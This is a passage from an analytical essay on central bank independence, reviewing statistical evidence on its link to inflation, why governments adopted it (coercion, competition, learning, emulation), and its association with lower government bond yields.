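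Posen proposed that the common cause is the political strength of banks and other financial firms. Unexpected inflation hurts them, they advise governments on monetary policy, and they can defend a central bank when high interest rates make it unpopular. He built an index of this strength from four facts about a country. A country gets one point if its banks may combine at least two of ordinary lending, securities and insurance, because this makes the financial sector more united. It gets up to one more if somebody other than the central bank supervises the banks, because this removes a source of conflict between the banks and the central bank. It gets another point for a federal constitution, which gives organised national groups more influence. Posen then subtracts the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, since lobbying is easier with a few strong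 parties.

In 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989, he found that a typical difference in this index went with a legal independence score 0.10 higher and inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he took financial opposition into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The results were similar but weaker in a sample of 32 countries, 15 of them developing.

The argument also explains why the law might matter least where inflation is worst. Posen describes how Brazilian banks adapted to very high inflation by investing in automation and local branches, and then made large profits from the inflation. Their profitability fell when Brazil introduced a stable new currency, the real, in 1994. Banks that profit from inflation have no reason to protect a governor who fights it.

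Posen's statistics support only part of this explanation. Whether banks may combine several kinds of business, the most direct measure of how united they are, had no clear effect on inflation. In the larger sample, federalism was the only one of his four measures with a reliable effect in every version of the analysis. Federal states may have low inflation for reasons unrelated to the financial sector, such as the number of politicians who can block a change to the central bank's law. His work therefore gives good reason to doubt that the statute alone kept inflation low, but less reason to credit the financial sector.

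Campillo and Miron examined other possible causes of inflation alongside central bank independence. They studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and first reproduced the earlier findings with their own data. Then they controlled for how much each country traded, how stable its politics were, how much its government spent, how easily it could collect ordinary taxes and how much inflation it had had before. With these controls, central bank independence and Posen's index hardly mattered. Countries that traded more and had stable governments had lower inflation. Governments with large spending needs and weak tax systems had higher inflation, apparently because they printed money as a substitute for taxes.

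Controlling for past inflation may understate the effect of independence. If an independent bank kept inflation low in the 1960s, and low inflation then continued by habit, a regression that holds past inflation constant will attribute the later low inflation to habit rather than to the bank. Campillo and Miron attach significant caveats to all their conclusions, but they show that the famous correlation between independence and low inflation is much weaker evidence than a two-variable chart suggests.

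### Inflation fell almost everywhere

From the early 1980s, inflation fell in most of the world while governments made their central banks more independent. Two trends in opposite directions will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Garriga and Rodriguez (2023), in *Central bank independence and inflation volatility in developing countries*, show both trends for developing countries and note that the correlation between them is not high.

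A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of central bank reform. Suppose that inflation falls from 20 to 6 per cent in countries that reform their central banks, and from 15 to 5 per cent in countries that do not. Inflation falls by 14 points with reform and by 10 points without it, so the reform explains at most 4 points. Even those 4 points are doubtful if governments tend to reform after a crisis, because unusually high inflation often comes down anyway.

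Inflation also dropped in Australia, which Garriga still counts among the countries without a legally independent central bank. It averaged 8 per cent in the 1980s and stayed at around 2 or 3 per cent for most of the following quarter-century. Governments that did reform tended to adopt several measures at once. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) point out that Argentina tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it made its central bank independent, and that in several countries inflation began falling some years before the reform. They therefore interpret their estimates as the effect of a whole package of anti-inflation measures.

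### What happened after the reforms

By the 2000s, dozens of countries had reformed their central banks, so economists could study what followed instead of comparing countries whose laws hardly changed. Acemoglu and colleagues expected reform to matter most in countries with moderate limits on what politicians can do. Inflation is usually low where courts, parliaments and elections already restrain politicians, so a new law has little to improve. British inflation was already low before the Bank of England became independent. Politicians can ignore the law in countries where nothing restrains them. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995 and later had hyperinflation.

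Their results, which rely on an existing score for how tightly each country constrains its executive, broadly fit this expectation. Inflation fell after reform in countries with intermediate constraints, and reform made no difference in those with the strongest. In countries with the weakest constraints, they usually found no effect, but some versions of the test showed a fall. They could not reject that reform worked equally well in the weak and intermediate groups, so the evidence that central bank laws fail under unchecked rulers is weaker than the Zimbabwean example suggests.

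They also found signs that politicians turned to government spending after losing control of monetary policy. In countries where inflation fell after reform, government spending tended to rise as a share of the economy, though this result was less robust. In Colombia, whose central bank became independent in 1991, President Ernesto Samper faced impeachment over drug money in his 1994 election campaign. Colombian commentators argued that he kept his allies by spending more, including on large pay rises for teachers, because he could no longer offer cheap credit from the central bank. Researchers who looked only at inflation would count this reform as a success and miss the spending.

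Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks (2015, *International Organization*) studied 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 and asked whether democracy makes legal independence more effective. They noted that a central bank can lower inflation by printing less money or by persuading people to expect lower inflation, so that they are willing to hold the money already in circulation. They argued that independence restrains the printing of money mainly in democracies, where interference is easier to see, and they found support for this and for a separate effect through expectations.

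Garriga and Rodriguez found that legal independence was also associated with steadier inflation in 96 developing countries from 1980 to 2014, even after controlling for the level of inflation. This matters because unpredictable prices make long contracts risky. The association was stronger in more democratic countries, which may not conflict with the finding of Acemoglu and colleagues that reform had no effect where constraints on politicians were strongest. Garriga and Rodriguez excluded rich countries, so many of their more democratic countries probably belong in the intermediate group, where Acemoglu and colleagues found the largest gains.

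The most recent evidence supports legal independence more than evidence from the 1980s did. Alter and colleagues at the IMF studied up to 137 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2024, mainly to learn about borrowing costs, and found that stronger legal independence went with lower and less volatile inflation. Cukierman and colleagues had found no such relationship in developing countries before 1990. Statutes may have come to matter more as more of these countries became democracies. The governments willing to pass a strict central bank law in these years may also have been the ones already getting their budgets under control.

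In 2010 Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies of independence and inflation in a meta-analysis, which treats each study's estimate as one observation. They found that published results leaned towards showing an effect, as happens when journals prefer clear findings to null ones, but that independence still appeared to lower inflation after they corrected for this. The correction accounts for missing studies but not for a weakness that most of the studies share, such as the difficulty of separating the effect of an independence law from the effect of the kind of government that passes one.

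That difficulty is the main limit on what these regressions can show. They can establish that independence and low inflation go together, how large the difference is and in which countries it appears. Economists can also compare each country with its own past and subtract the change in countries that did not reform, which removes the effects of the worldwide fall in inflation and of any permanent national trait. To show that independence itself lowers inflation, they would need something that pushed some governments into reform and had no other influence on prices. This is hard to find because most causes of reform, including financial crises and new democratic constitutions, affect inflation directly. Anyone comparing governments that follow AI advice with governments that ignore it would face the same difficulty, since well-run governments might adopt it first and would have done well without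 it.

### What a finance minister could have known in 1993

In 1993, officials advising a finance minister in a rich country could have reported that several indexes, applied to decades of data, all linked central bank independence with lower inflation. Inflation was around three to five percentage points a year lower in countries with very independent banks than in those with very dependent ones, and nobody had found that independence reduced growth or raised unemployment. To be fair, the officials should have added that Japan did not fit the pattern and that Alesina and Summers themselves suspected that history might explain the German case. Posen published a first version of his argument that year as *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*.

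They would also have had to admit that the studies contained almost no evidence about the effects of reform. Central bank laws had changed so rarely that Alesina and Summers treated them as fixed, and they judged the recent changes too new to affect their results. The minister knew how countries with long-established independent banks had performed, but not what happened in the first years after a government made its central bank independent. A minister with inflation of 8 per cent could still sensibly have tried reform, since the likely gain was worthwhile, there was no known downside and parliament could repeal the law if it failed.

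In a developing country, the same officials should have advised against expecting much from a statute. The best study available found that such laws made no difference to inflation there, and that inflation was lower where governments left their central bank governors in office. A minister could have started to act on that finding by keeping the governor in office. Yet most of the 1990s reforms took place in new and democratising states, where the statistics gave the least reason to expect a new law to work.

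## Statistical studies of who adopted independence and when

Most of the governments that reformed their central banks in the 1990s could not have relied on the inflation statistics, so researchers have looked for other reasons why they acted. They usually list every country in every year, mark the years when a central bank law changed, and look for what the reforming countries had in common just beforehand.

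The simplest possibility is that each government was reacting to its own problems. If the credibility argument is right, a country with high inflation has a reason to make its central bank independent whatever other countries do. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, objected that researchers too often assumed that governments make such choices alone. They described four ways one government's choice can affect another's: coercion (which includes conditionality), competition, learning, and emulation (imitation). Their article introduces studies of investment treaties, tax policy, cuts in public-sector employment and democracy. It mentions central banks only in passing, but the four routes apply just as well to central bank laws.

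### Four routes and what each predicts

Coercion means that a powerful state or lender uses money, threats or its control of information to get a policy it wants. To show that the IMF spread central bank independence by coercion, a researcher would need evidence that the IMF favoured the reform and that the countries adopting it depended heavily on IMF money. Even that evidence might not prove coercion. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argued that governments often accept IMF loans because they want somebody else to impose the conditions. In the data, a finance minister who wanted an independent central bank but could not persuade the cabinet would look the same as one under pressure from abroad.

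Under competition, a government gives up a power it would rather keep because a rival has done so and may now attract investment or export orders. This can happen even if the reform does nothing useful, as long as investors believe it does. Countries would then be expected to follow others like themselves. A small textile exporter would watch other small textile exporters more closely than the United States. Simmons and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for measuring competition by how open a country's economy was. They think researchers should ask whether the country's rivals had changed their policies, since an open economy faces little pressure if none of its rivals has reformed.

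Learning means that governments see what happened to earlier reformers and revise their beliefs. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that independence laws reduce inflation and that they have no effect. She expects inflation to fall in 80 per cent of reforming countries if the laws work, and in 60 per cent if they don't, because inflation is falling almost everywhere. After seeing inflation fall in five reforming countries in a row, she should put the chance that the laws work at about 81 per cent. A minister who forgets the worldwide fall, and thinks inflation would drop in only 20 per cent of countries if the laws had no effect, will reach 94 per cent after two such cases.

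Two ministers can learn from the same facts, and one of them can draw conclusions too quickly. Simmons and colleagues accept that governments can learn the wrong lesson. They also warn of what economists call herding, in which each government treats earlier adoptions as evidence and ignores what it knows about its own situation. The tenth adopter may then be acting on no better information than the second.

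Governments that adopt a policy through emulation don't need evidence that it works. They copy states they admire or regard as peers, or follow whatever the experts of the day recommend. The clearest sign of emulation is a government adopting a policy it cannot carry out. David Strang and Patricia Chang found that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but only the developed ones went on to spend more on welfare. Simmons and colleagues doubt that the poorer governments were acting in bad faith, and suggest that respectable states had come to be expected to sign such treaties.

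| Route | Why a government reforms | Who should reform next | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A lender or powerful state demands it | Countries that depend on that lender or state | Reform follows loans or membership talks, whatever peers are doing |
| Competition | It fears losing investment or exports | Countries whose closest economic rivals have reformed | Reform follows a rival's decision, before anyone can see the results |
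| Learning | It has better information about the effects | Countries that can observe successful reformers | Reform speeds up after good results abroad and slows after bad ones |
| Emulation | It wants to resemble respected states | Countries with regional, cultural or professional ties to earlier reformers | Reform reaches countries that don't need it or can't carry it out |

The overall pace of adoption cannot show whether countries influenced one another or acted separately. Simmons and colleagues plotted the spread of privatisation, open capital markets and democracy, and each formed an S-shaped curve, with a few early movers, then a rush, then a levelling off. Garriga's world average for central bank independence has also levelled off, barely changing since 2010. Diffusion typically produces an S-curve, but countries acting separately could produce one too, if the pressure to reform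 rose steadily everywhere and most countries gave way at a similar point, with a few giving way much earlier or later. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know when each country adopted independence and what it was exposed to at the time.

### Trading partners and trading rivals

In *Globalization Pressures and the State*, Polillo and Guillén tested whether a country was more likely to reform its central bank if it was closely connected to countries whose central banks were already independent. They measured this connection in two ways, both based on trade. Their regressions cover 71 countries from 1990 to 2000 (620 country-years), a smaller sample than the one behind their well-known count of reforms.

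One measure, in its simplest form, is the share of a country's trade that is with countries whose central banks are independent. If a country does half its trade with such countries, its score is 0.5. If another partner, accounting for 30 per cent of its trade, then makes its bank independent, the score rises to 0.8, although nothing has changed at home. Officials, bankers and exporters in countries that trade heavily with each other deal with one another regularly, so this measure could reflect advice and example as well as pressure.

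The other measure is how much a country competes with such countries by selling the same goods. Two coffee exporters may trade almost nothing with each other and still be close rivals, because they sell to the same buyers and appeal to the same investors. If one makes its central bank independent, the other's score goes up. This is close to the test that Simmons and colleagues recommended a year later, since it depends on what a country's rivals have done rather than on how open its own economy is.

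A one-standard-deviation rise in trade ties, roughly the step from an average country to one that scores higher than five-sixths of the sample, raised the chance of reform by about 102 per cent. An equivalent rise in trade rivalry raised it by about 97 per cent, and in IMF lending by 18.5 per cent. These are increases on a low starting point. At the lowest cutoff that Polillo and Guillén used to decide what counted as adoption, their data contain 37 reforms, or about 6 for every 100 country-years. The table applies their estimates to that average rate.

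| Country | Chance of reform in a given year | Chance of reform within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Average on everything | 6.0% | 26% |
| One standard deviation more IMF lending | 7.1% | 31% |
| One standard deviation more rivalry with independent-bank countries | 11.8% | 46% |
| One standard deviation more trade with independent-bank countries | 12.1% | 47% |

On these numbers, even a country surrounded by reformers was slightly more likely than not to leave its law unchanged for five years. But the difference between 26 and 47 per cent is large for a decision that economists usually explain by domestic inflation.

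The domestic political variables that Polillo and Guillén included had small effects, and countries with higher inflation were no more likely to reform. The inflation result is a problem for the credibility argument, though a defender could reply that governments often reform to protect a fall in inflation that has already begun, as it had in several of the countries that Acemoglu and colleagues studied. Such a government has a credibility problem, because the public may expect inflation to return, but its country would appear in a regression as one with moderate inflation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that governments reformed in response to current inflation than against credibility as a motive.

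### Weaknesses in the trade results

Polillo and Guillén had only 37 reforms to study. A common statistical rule of thumb calls for about ten events for each explanation a model tests at once, which would allow three or four, and they tested more. With so few events, a handful of countries can change an estimate a lot. The direction of the trade results is therefore more believable than their size, and the sample is too small to make the gap between 102 and 97 per cent meaningful.

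The trade-tie result also weakens at the strictest cutoff for what counts as a reform. This may be because that cutoff leaves even fewer events to study, or because countries followed their trading partners in making modest changes to the law but had other reasons for drastic ones.

As more countries reformed during the 1990s, almost every country's trading partners and rivals became more likely to have independent central banks, so both measures tended to rise each year. So did many other things, including the number of economists trained to recommend independence and the amount of money that could leave a country at short notice. Any of these can look like the influence of trading partners unless the model separates differences between countries from the common trend.

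Polillo and Guillén found that foreign investment had no significant effect on adoption, though one would expect it to matter most if governments were trying to impress investors. This counts less against that explanation than it seems to, because a country can receive a great deal of investment without facing any rival that has reformed. Simmons and colleagues warned against using that sort of exposure as a stand-in for competition. Still, Polillo and Guillén's evidence is of competition in goods, and the reader must infer competition for capital from it. Bodea and Hicks studied capital directly and found that competition for it made reform more likely.

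Trade overlap may also be a proxy for other influences, because countries trade mostly with their neighbours and have much else in common with them. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic competed to sell manufactured goods to Germany in the 1990s. They had also all left communism at the same time, borrowed from the IMF and hoped to join the European Union, which expected its members to have independent central banks. A model that included only trade data would attribute their reforms to trade competition. Adding IMF lending as a variable helps, but it does not control for applications for EU membership or for officials reading the same textbooks.

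Rivalry and learning are even harder to distinguish in such data. A government that reforms soon after its main rival may fear losing investors, or it may have seen the rival's inflation fall. Simmons and colleagues proposed that if governments are learning, adoption should depend on the reform's success elsewhere. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons used this approach in a study of investment treaties in the same collection. They found that developing countries were much more likely to sign a treaty if their rivals had signed. They also found some sign of learning, because signatures rose in years when earlier treaties were most strongly linked to new investment. Polillo and Guillén's two measures record whether a country's partners and rivals had independent banks, but not whether those banks had succeeded. The spread of central bank independence is modest evidence in its favour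 if governments reformed because they had learned that it works, but if they reformed because rivals had, it is evidence only of what they thought investors wanted.

### Fifty years of reforms

Romelli studied the same question using a much larger set of laws. His 2022 study, which introduced his 42-feature index, found 286 changes in independence among 155 countries from 1972 to 2017, compared with the 37 events in Polillo and Guillén's study. His main regressions explain the yearly change in a country's score. They compare each country with its own average and remove effects shared by all countries in a given year, so permanent national traits and worldwide trends cannot produce the results. The fullest version covers 133 countries because some lack data on politics and debt.

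He tested several influences together. One, which he calls regional pressure, is the difference between the average score of a country's region and the country's own score. The table gives his estimates of how much each influence added to a country's yearly change on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Influence | All countries | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional pressure (per full point of difference) | 0.042* | none | 0.080 |
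| IMF loan in the previous two years | 0.004 | none | 0.004 |
| Joining a monetary union within five years | 0.042 | 0.044 | none |
| Inflation above 20% in the previous two years | 0.005 | none | 0.005* |
| Change of cabinet | none | 0.013* | none |
| Unusually strong growth | none | 0.005* | none |
| First year of democracy | 0.029 | not reported | 0.029 |

*An asterisk marks estimates that meet only the looser 10 per cent standard of statistical significance. "None" means no effect that met even that standard. The figures for democracy come from a separate version of the regression.*

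For example, a developing country that scores 0.4 in a region averaging 0.6 has a gap of 0.2, which adds 0.016 to its score each year. Preparing to join a monetary union adds 0.042 a year for five years, or just over a fifth of the whole scale. A recent IMF loan adds only about 0.004 a year for two years, a quarter of the yearly gain from the regional gap. That is an average over many loans that led to no change in the law and a few that led to a large one. If the reforms that followed loans typically raised the score by 0.1, roughly one loan in twelve would have produced a reform that would not otherwise have happened.

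Romelli checked the IMF result by giving countries random false loan dates, and the effect disappeared, so the timing of real loans does matter. When he broke down the laws, IMF loans went with stricter limits on lending to the government and with changes to how the bank makes monetary policy, but had no clear effect on who appoints the governor. This fits a lender worried that a borrower will print money to pay its bills. Niclas Berggren and colleagues had earlier found that countries with IMF loans took longer to reform. Romelli attributes the difference to their data, since they asked central banks to name their own reform year and did not measure how large the reform was. Still, a borrower's government may have wanted the change itself, as Vreeland suggested, and only the text of the loan agreements could show what the lender asked for.

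Romelli found that developing countries made their central banks more independent after severe inflation, while Polillo and Guillén found that higher inflation had no effect. They used different measures. Romelli tested only whether inflation had recently passed 20 per cent, and a government may ignore the difference between 6 and 12 per cent but still feel forced to act at 50. His data also include the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation above 20 per cent was common. The effect he found is small, though, and he found none in rich countries. Few rich countries had inflation above 20 per cent in those years, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence either way.

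Banking crises, currency crashes and government defaults did not lead to more independence, and financial crises tended to reduce it. Part of the reduction comes from how Romelli scores the law. After a banking crisis, governments often make the central bank responsible for supervising banks. His index, like the one by Grilli and his colleagues, lowers the score for this because it treats supervision as a possible conflict of interest. He repeated the main analysis without supervision and got similar results. Financial crises also led to laws that passed more of the central bank's profits to the government, which reduces its independence however supervision is scored.

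The two studies roughly agree on domestic politics. Romelli found that a country's level of democracy had no clear effect on reform, but that moving from dictatorship to democracy did. More nationalist governments tended to reduce independence. Rich countries were more likely to reform after a change of cabinet or a period of strong growth, though both effects are weak. His example of reform after a change of cabinet is Britain's in 1997, announced within days of an election. Romelli also cites Peter Moser's finding that central banks in rich democracies have more legal independence where the legislative process has more checks and balances. This is compatible with the weak results on timing. Constitutions rarely change, so they may help to explain how independent a bank is without explaining why the law changed in a particular year.

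### How solid the regional result is

Regional pressure is the closest measure of diffusion in Romelli's study, but its significance depends on the method. Regional pressure and past inflation both lost their significance when he used a method that drops countries whose laws never changed and tested only whether a reform happened. IMF loans remained weakly significant, and so did monetary union among rich countries and in the full sample. He thinks regional pressure and inflation mainly make large reforms more likely. Another method, which treats countries within 2,000 or 4,000 kilometres of each other as neighbours, supported the regional effect. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

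The cause of this pattern is less clear. A country that lags behind its neighbours and then catches up may be copying them, competing with them, or responding late to the same event. Some regional convergence involves no influence between governments. In a dataset organised by country, the 2010 reform of the Central Bank of West African States appears as eight lagging countries each deciding to catch up with the rest of Africa. Romelli adjusted his estimates for the resemblance between observations from the same country, but that adjustment does not treat the eight members' changes as a single decision.

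Polillo and Guillén's trade measures avoid some of this, because trade rivals can be on different continents. If the two findings describe the same process, together they suggest that governments responded to particular other governments, and not only to a general mood. Romelli also found that reform tended to follow when a country opened its economy to trade and finance, but not when it had wider social and political contact with the world, which favours economic motives. But openness is the indirect measure that Simmons and colleagues criticised, and a government that opens its economy and frees its central bank in the same period may be following a single programme of reform.

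Romelli's evidence has its largest gap in the countries that reformed most. He could not obtain the central bank laws that most former socialist countries had before 1990, so in most cases his data begin with their first post-communist law and do not count it as a reform. Those laws make up a large part of the surge that he and others set out to explain. His estimates describe countries that amended an existing law better than they describe Ukraine or Estonia, where parliament wrote a new one. Even for the countries he does cover, the full model explains only 12 per cent of the variation in yearly changes, which leaves most decisions about when to reform unexplained. It explains 32 per cent in rich countries, where joining the euro was the main influence.

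### Independence as a mark of good government

Kathleen McNamara, a political scientist, thinks it is a mistake to look for economic reasons. In *Rational Fictions*, McNamara (2002) argues that the studies do not show that inflation is as serious a problem as advocates of independence assumed, or that delegation reliably gives better results. She draws instead on the sociology of organisations, in which firms, schools and agencies often come to resemble one another because they copy whichever model people regard as modern and proper. On her account, political leaders found an independent central bank attractive in uncertain economic times because it made their policy look legitimate. Delegation seems rational and acceptable in a democracy, she argues, because a shared culture defines it that way.

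Several statistical results fit the explanation that governments adopt central bank independence for the sake of appearance. Countries with higher inflation were no more likely to reform in Polillo and Guillén's data, and new democracies, which have the most to gain from looking like established ones, reformed more than other countries in Romelli's. Cukierman and colleagues found a gap between law and practice, which would also fit, since a government that wants only the appearance of independence has little reason to close it.

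Other results fit McNamara's account less well. If leaders adopt independence when the economy is uncertain, banking crises and currency crashes should lead to it, and Romelli found that they did not. New democracies may also have had practical reasons to protect a central bank, unrelated to appearances, because their governments often needed foreign loans and expected to lose elections. McNamara could answer that Romelli's method would miss most of what she describes. His regressions can detect imitation of neighbours, but they remove whatever affected all countries in the same year, which would include a worldwide fashion for independence.

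There is some direct testimony that such a fashion existed among economists. Debelle, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, recalled that independence was "all the rage" in 1994, when he and Stanley Fischer asked how independent a central bank should be. Debelle was writing his doctoral thesis on the subject at MIT while Posen was writing one at Harvard. Simmons and colleagues give central bank independence as an example of a solution that a community of experts can promote to governments simply by arguing for it. They caution, however, that the influence may run from politicians to economists. Latin American governments may have sent students to the University of Chicago because they already favoured free-market policies, in which case the economists who came home were carrying out a choice that politicians had already made.

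The popularity of independence among experts did not always change the law. Debelle was deputy governor of Australia's central bank when he gave his speech, at a conference marking twenty years of Bank of England independence. Australia drew its economists from the same universities as other rich countries and competed for the same capital, yet by Garriga's scoring its central bank was still not legally independent in 2023.

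## Evidence from bond yields and capital flows

Australia has kept borrowing without a legally independent central bank, but few poorer countries could count on doing the same. Many needed foreign money and lacked a long record of low inflation. According to the investor argument, these countries made their central banks independent because governments that fail to reassure lenders pay more for loans or get none.

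### What a lender fears

Suppose an investor lends a government 100 units of its own currency for five years at a fixed rate. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the 100 units repaid at the end will buy what 86 buy today. If they rise by 10 per cent a year, the 100 units will buy what 62 buy today. The government has repaid in full either way, so the investor cannot claim a breach of contract. Kern and Seddon (2020), in *The Politics of Reversing Central Bank Independence*, argue that separating the central bank from the government helps to solve this problem, and that whether independence lasts depends partly on lenders' willingness and ability to keep the two apart.

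Lenders charge for the risk of high inflation. If they see a 20 per cent chance of 10 per cent inflation and otherwise expect 3 per cent, their average forecast is 4.4 per cent, and they will want at least that much interest to break even after inflation. If a new central bank law persuades them that the chance is only 5 per cent, the average falls to 3.35 per cent and the government can borrow about one percentage point more cheaply, even if inflation in an ordinary year stays at 3 per cent.

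The law may also signal how the government intends to behave in general. This works only if a government that plans to inflate finds the law harder to pass than one that doesn't, because otherwise both would pass it and lenders would learn nothing. Lenders abroad can at least read a statute, unlike an official's habit of following AI advice.

The argument fits some kinds of capital better than others. Domestic inflation does not erode a debt owed in dollars, and developing countries that borrowed abroad in the 1990s mostly did so in foreign currencies. Their lenders worried about default, which an independent central bank affects only indirectly. A factory's price rises with inflation, so a company that builds one has less to fear from inflation than a holder of local-currency bonds, though it may still want a stable currency.

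### Governments short of money

*Gatekeepers of Growth* (1997), the political scientist Sylvia Maxfield's study of central banks in developing countries, makes the best-known case that governments granted independence to impress investors. She expected politicians to use independence to signal creditworthiness when their country needed money to cover its foreign payments and had few controls on capital, and when they thought investors would respond and felt secure in office. The last condition contradicts the theory that governments make their central banks independent because they expect to lose power and want to constrain their successors. On Maxfield's account, politicians who expect to lose office soon have little reason to build the country's reputation.

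Garriga (2010), in *Determinants of Central Bank Independence in Developing Countries*, tested a similar argument statistically. She counted a country as needing capital when it had trouble growing and was losing foreign direct investment or carrying a heavy foreign debt. The government of such a country has to attract investors or borrow, and without a reputation to rely on, it has to offer investors and lenders something. Garriga expected it to meet their demands whatever domestic interest groups wanted.

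Garriga found that developing countries did make their central banks more independent when they needed capital, but the same need had the opposite effect in developed countries. This supports the signalling argument, since a rich country with an established reputation has less use for a signal and may prefer to keep control of interest rates when capital is short. She also found that changes in independence depended on how credible investors were likely to find them. The powers of presidents, the capacity of congresses and the distance between their preferences all affected the chance of reform, but not in the directions she had predicted.

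These results are hard to reconcile with Romelli's finding that currency crashes and government defaults did not lead to more independence, since those are the moments when a country is shortest of foreign money. The two findings may reflect different stages of trouble. A government with slow growth and rising debt can still hope that a better reputation will bring lenders back, while one that has just defaulted may find that no statute would help. The link Garriga found may also depend on how she defined need.

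Bodea and Hicks (2015), in *International finance and central bank independence*, found that competition for capital helped spread independence from country to country, and that countries with more independent banks then attracted more foreign direct investment and borrowed more cheaply. The two findings are stronger together, because governments might have sought a reward that investors never gave, or investors might have rewarded laws that governments had passed for other reasons. Together they suggest that governments competing for capital were roughly right about what investors wanted, though investors may also have been responding to other reforms that the same governments passed at the time.

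### What lenders have charged since 2010

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from the IMF working paper by Alter and colleagues. They collected yields on five-year local-currency government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets at the market price) for 40 emerging and developing countries, 15 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The average yield was 8.9 per cent. They compared each country with its own past, adjusting for public debt, the trade and income balance with the rest of the world, an index of country risk, global market conditions and anything that affected all countries in the same year.

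From 2010 to 2020, a rise of 0.1 in a country's legal independence score was associated with a bond yield 0.60 to 0.73 percentage points lower, depending on the version of the analysis. A rise of that size takes only a modest reform, such as raising the score for limits on lending to the government from 0.67 to 0.87 in the invented charter scored earlier. By the same estimates, a government could lower its yield as much by cutting public debt by about 10 per cent of GDP, which might take a decade. The margin of error is wide, however, and the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2 points.

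Alter and colleagues also tried to find out which fears a stricter law relieves. They split the five-year yield into the central bank's policy rate, a near-term risk premium (the three-month market rate minus the policy rate) and a term premium (the five-year yield minus the three-month rate). The term premium includes compensation for uncertainty about inflation in later years. If the policy rate is 6 per cent, the three-month rate 7 and the five-year yield 9, the risk premium is 1 percentage point and the term premium is 2. From 2010 to 2019, a rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 1.7 points in the risk premium and 0.6 to 0.7 in the term premium.

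Those two falls add up to at least 2 points, three times the fall in the yield. Alter and colleagues suggest that investors also expect an independent bank to set higher interest rates when inflation threatens, which would offset part of these falls. That is plausible, but the measures are crude. The near-term premium averages about minus 0.6 in their data, meaning that the three-month rate was usually below the policy rate, which is odd for a measure of fear. The effect on the term premium, the part closest to the original worry about inflation, also mostly disappears when they start the analysis in 2000.

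### How far to trust the estimate

Central bank laws rarely change, so a study that compares countries with their own past is based on few reforms. Garriga's dataset has 63 reforms in 192 countries during the 2010s. If the 40 countries in the IMF study changed their laws at the same rate, its result is based on about 13 reforms.

The study's findings for particular groups rest on even fewer changes in the law. Alter and colleagues report that, for each 0.1 on the index, the effect is 1.9 points stronger in countries whose central banks have an announced inflation target and 2.6 points stronger in sub-Saharan Africa. Both differences are significant only at the 10 per cent level. In one version, which scores only the limits on lending to the government, the two differences are identical to three decimal places. That would happen if the same one or two African inflation targeters accounted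 for all the relevant changes in the law.

The African result also depends on which index of independence is used. With Romelli's index in place of Garriga's, over the same decade, a higher score in sub-Saharan Africa goes with higher yields than elsewhere, again significant at the 10 per cent level. For all countries together, Romelli's index gives an average fall in yields of 0.64 points, nearly the same as Garriga's, but the margin of error is so large that the true effect could be zero or even a rise. A short summary of the work by Alter, Bersch and colleagues calls the main result robust across alternative indices of independence, but this is true only of variations on Garriga's index, not of Romelli's.

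Over 2005 to 2024, which includes the global financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, the link between central bank independence and bond yields disappears in most versions of the analysis. Alter and colleagues conclude that worldwide panics outweigh differences in national law, as investors rush to safe assets regardless of a country's statute. But their longer analysis also drops the adjustment for events that affect all countries in the same year. When they keep that adjustment and study 2005 to 2020, which includes the financial crisis, the main estimate is still 0.62 points, although it loses significance in some versions. The 2008 crisis therefore seems to have weakened the effect only a little. The link may have disappeared more because inflation and interest rates rose around the world after 2020 and the method no longer adjusts for such a common shock.

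*Central Bank Independence and Sovereign Borrowing*, a World Bank paper by Athanasopoulos, Fraccaroli and colleagues (2025), covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 with an index of legal limits on central bank lending to the government. It finds that tighter limits led to significantly lower government interest rates in developing countries but had no significant effect in advanced economies. This agrees with Garriga's account of motives, in which a need for money led developing countries to reform.

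In *The role of central bank independence and transparency in mitigating asymmetric information*, Chahine, Mc Cahery and Pudschedl (2025) compared the coupons, or stated interest rates, on government bonds issued between 1973 and 2018. Coupons were lower where central banks were more independent and more transparent, and lower still for countries in IMF programmes, particularly those with stronger institutions. Coupons record what the treasury agreed to pay, but a study of them leaves out governments that nobody will lend to, which have the strongest reason to send a signal.

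Chahine and colleagues also found that transparency and independence can substitute for each other, with transparency mattering more where independence is weaker. If so, a finance minister who wants to borrow more cheaply without giving up control of interest rates could publish more about how the central bank makes its decisions.

### What a government would save

Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion and government debt of $50 billion, a ratio close to the average in the IMF study. All of the debt is in local currency, in five-year bonds at a fixed 8.9 per cent, and a fifth of the bonds fall due each year. The annual interest bill is $4.45 billion. Parliament then passes a reform that raises the independence score by 0.1, and the yield on new bonds falls by 0.65 percentage points.

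| Year after the reform | Debt on the lower rate | Interest saved that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $65 million |
| 2 | $20 billion | $130 million |
| 3 | $30 billion | $195 million |
| 4 | $40 billion | $260 million |
| 5 | $50 billion | $325 million |

By the fifth year the government saves about a third of 1 per cent of GDP annually, or 7 per cent of its interest bill. Given the margin of error, the annual saving could be anywhere from about $150 million to $600 million. On these assumptions, a country that owes half its debt in dollars would save half as much.

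Part of the saving is only nominal. Alter and colleagues also found that a rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with inflation 0.46 to 0.77 points lower, about the same as the fall in the yield. If inflation and interest rates both drop by 0.65 points, the government pays less interest, but the money is worth more and tax receipts grow more slowly, so the real cost of new borrowing is unchanged. The government is worse off on its old bonds, because it still pays 8.9 per cent while inflation erodes the debt more slowly. The treasury gains in real terms only to the extent that lenders had been charging for uncertainty on top of actual inflation. The IMF estimates do not separate that charge from compensation for inflation.

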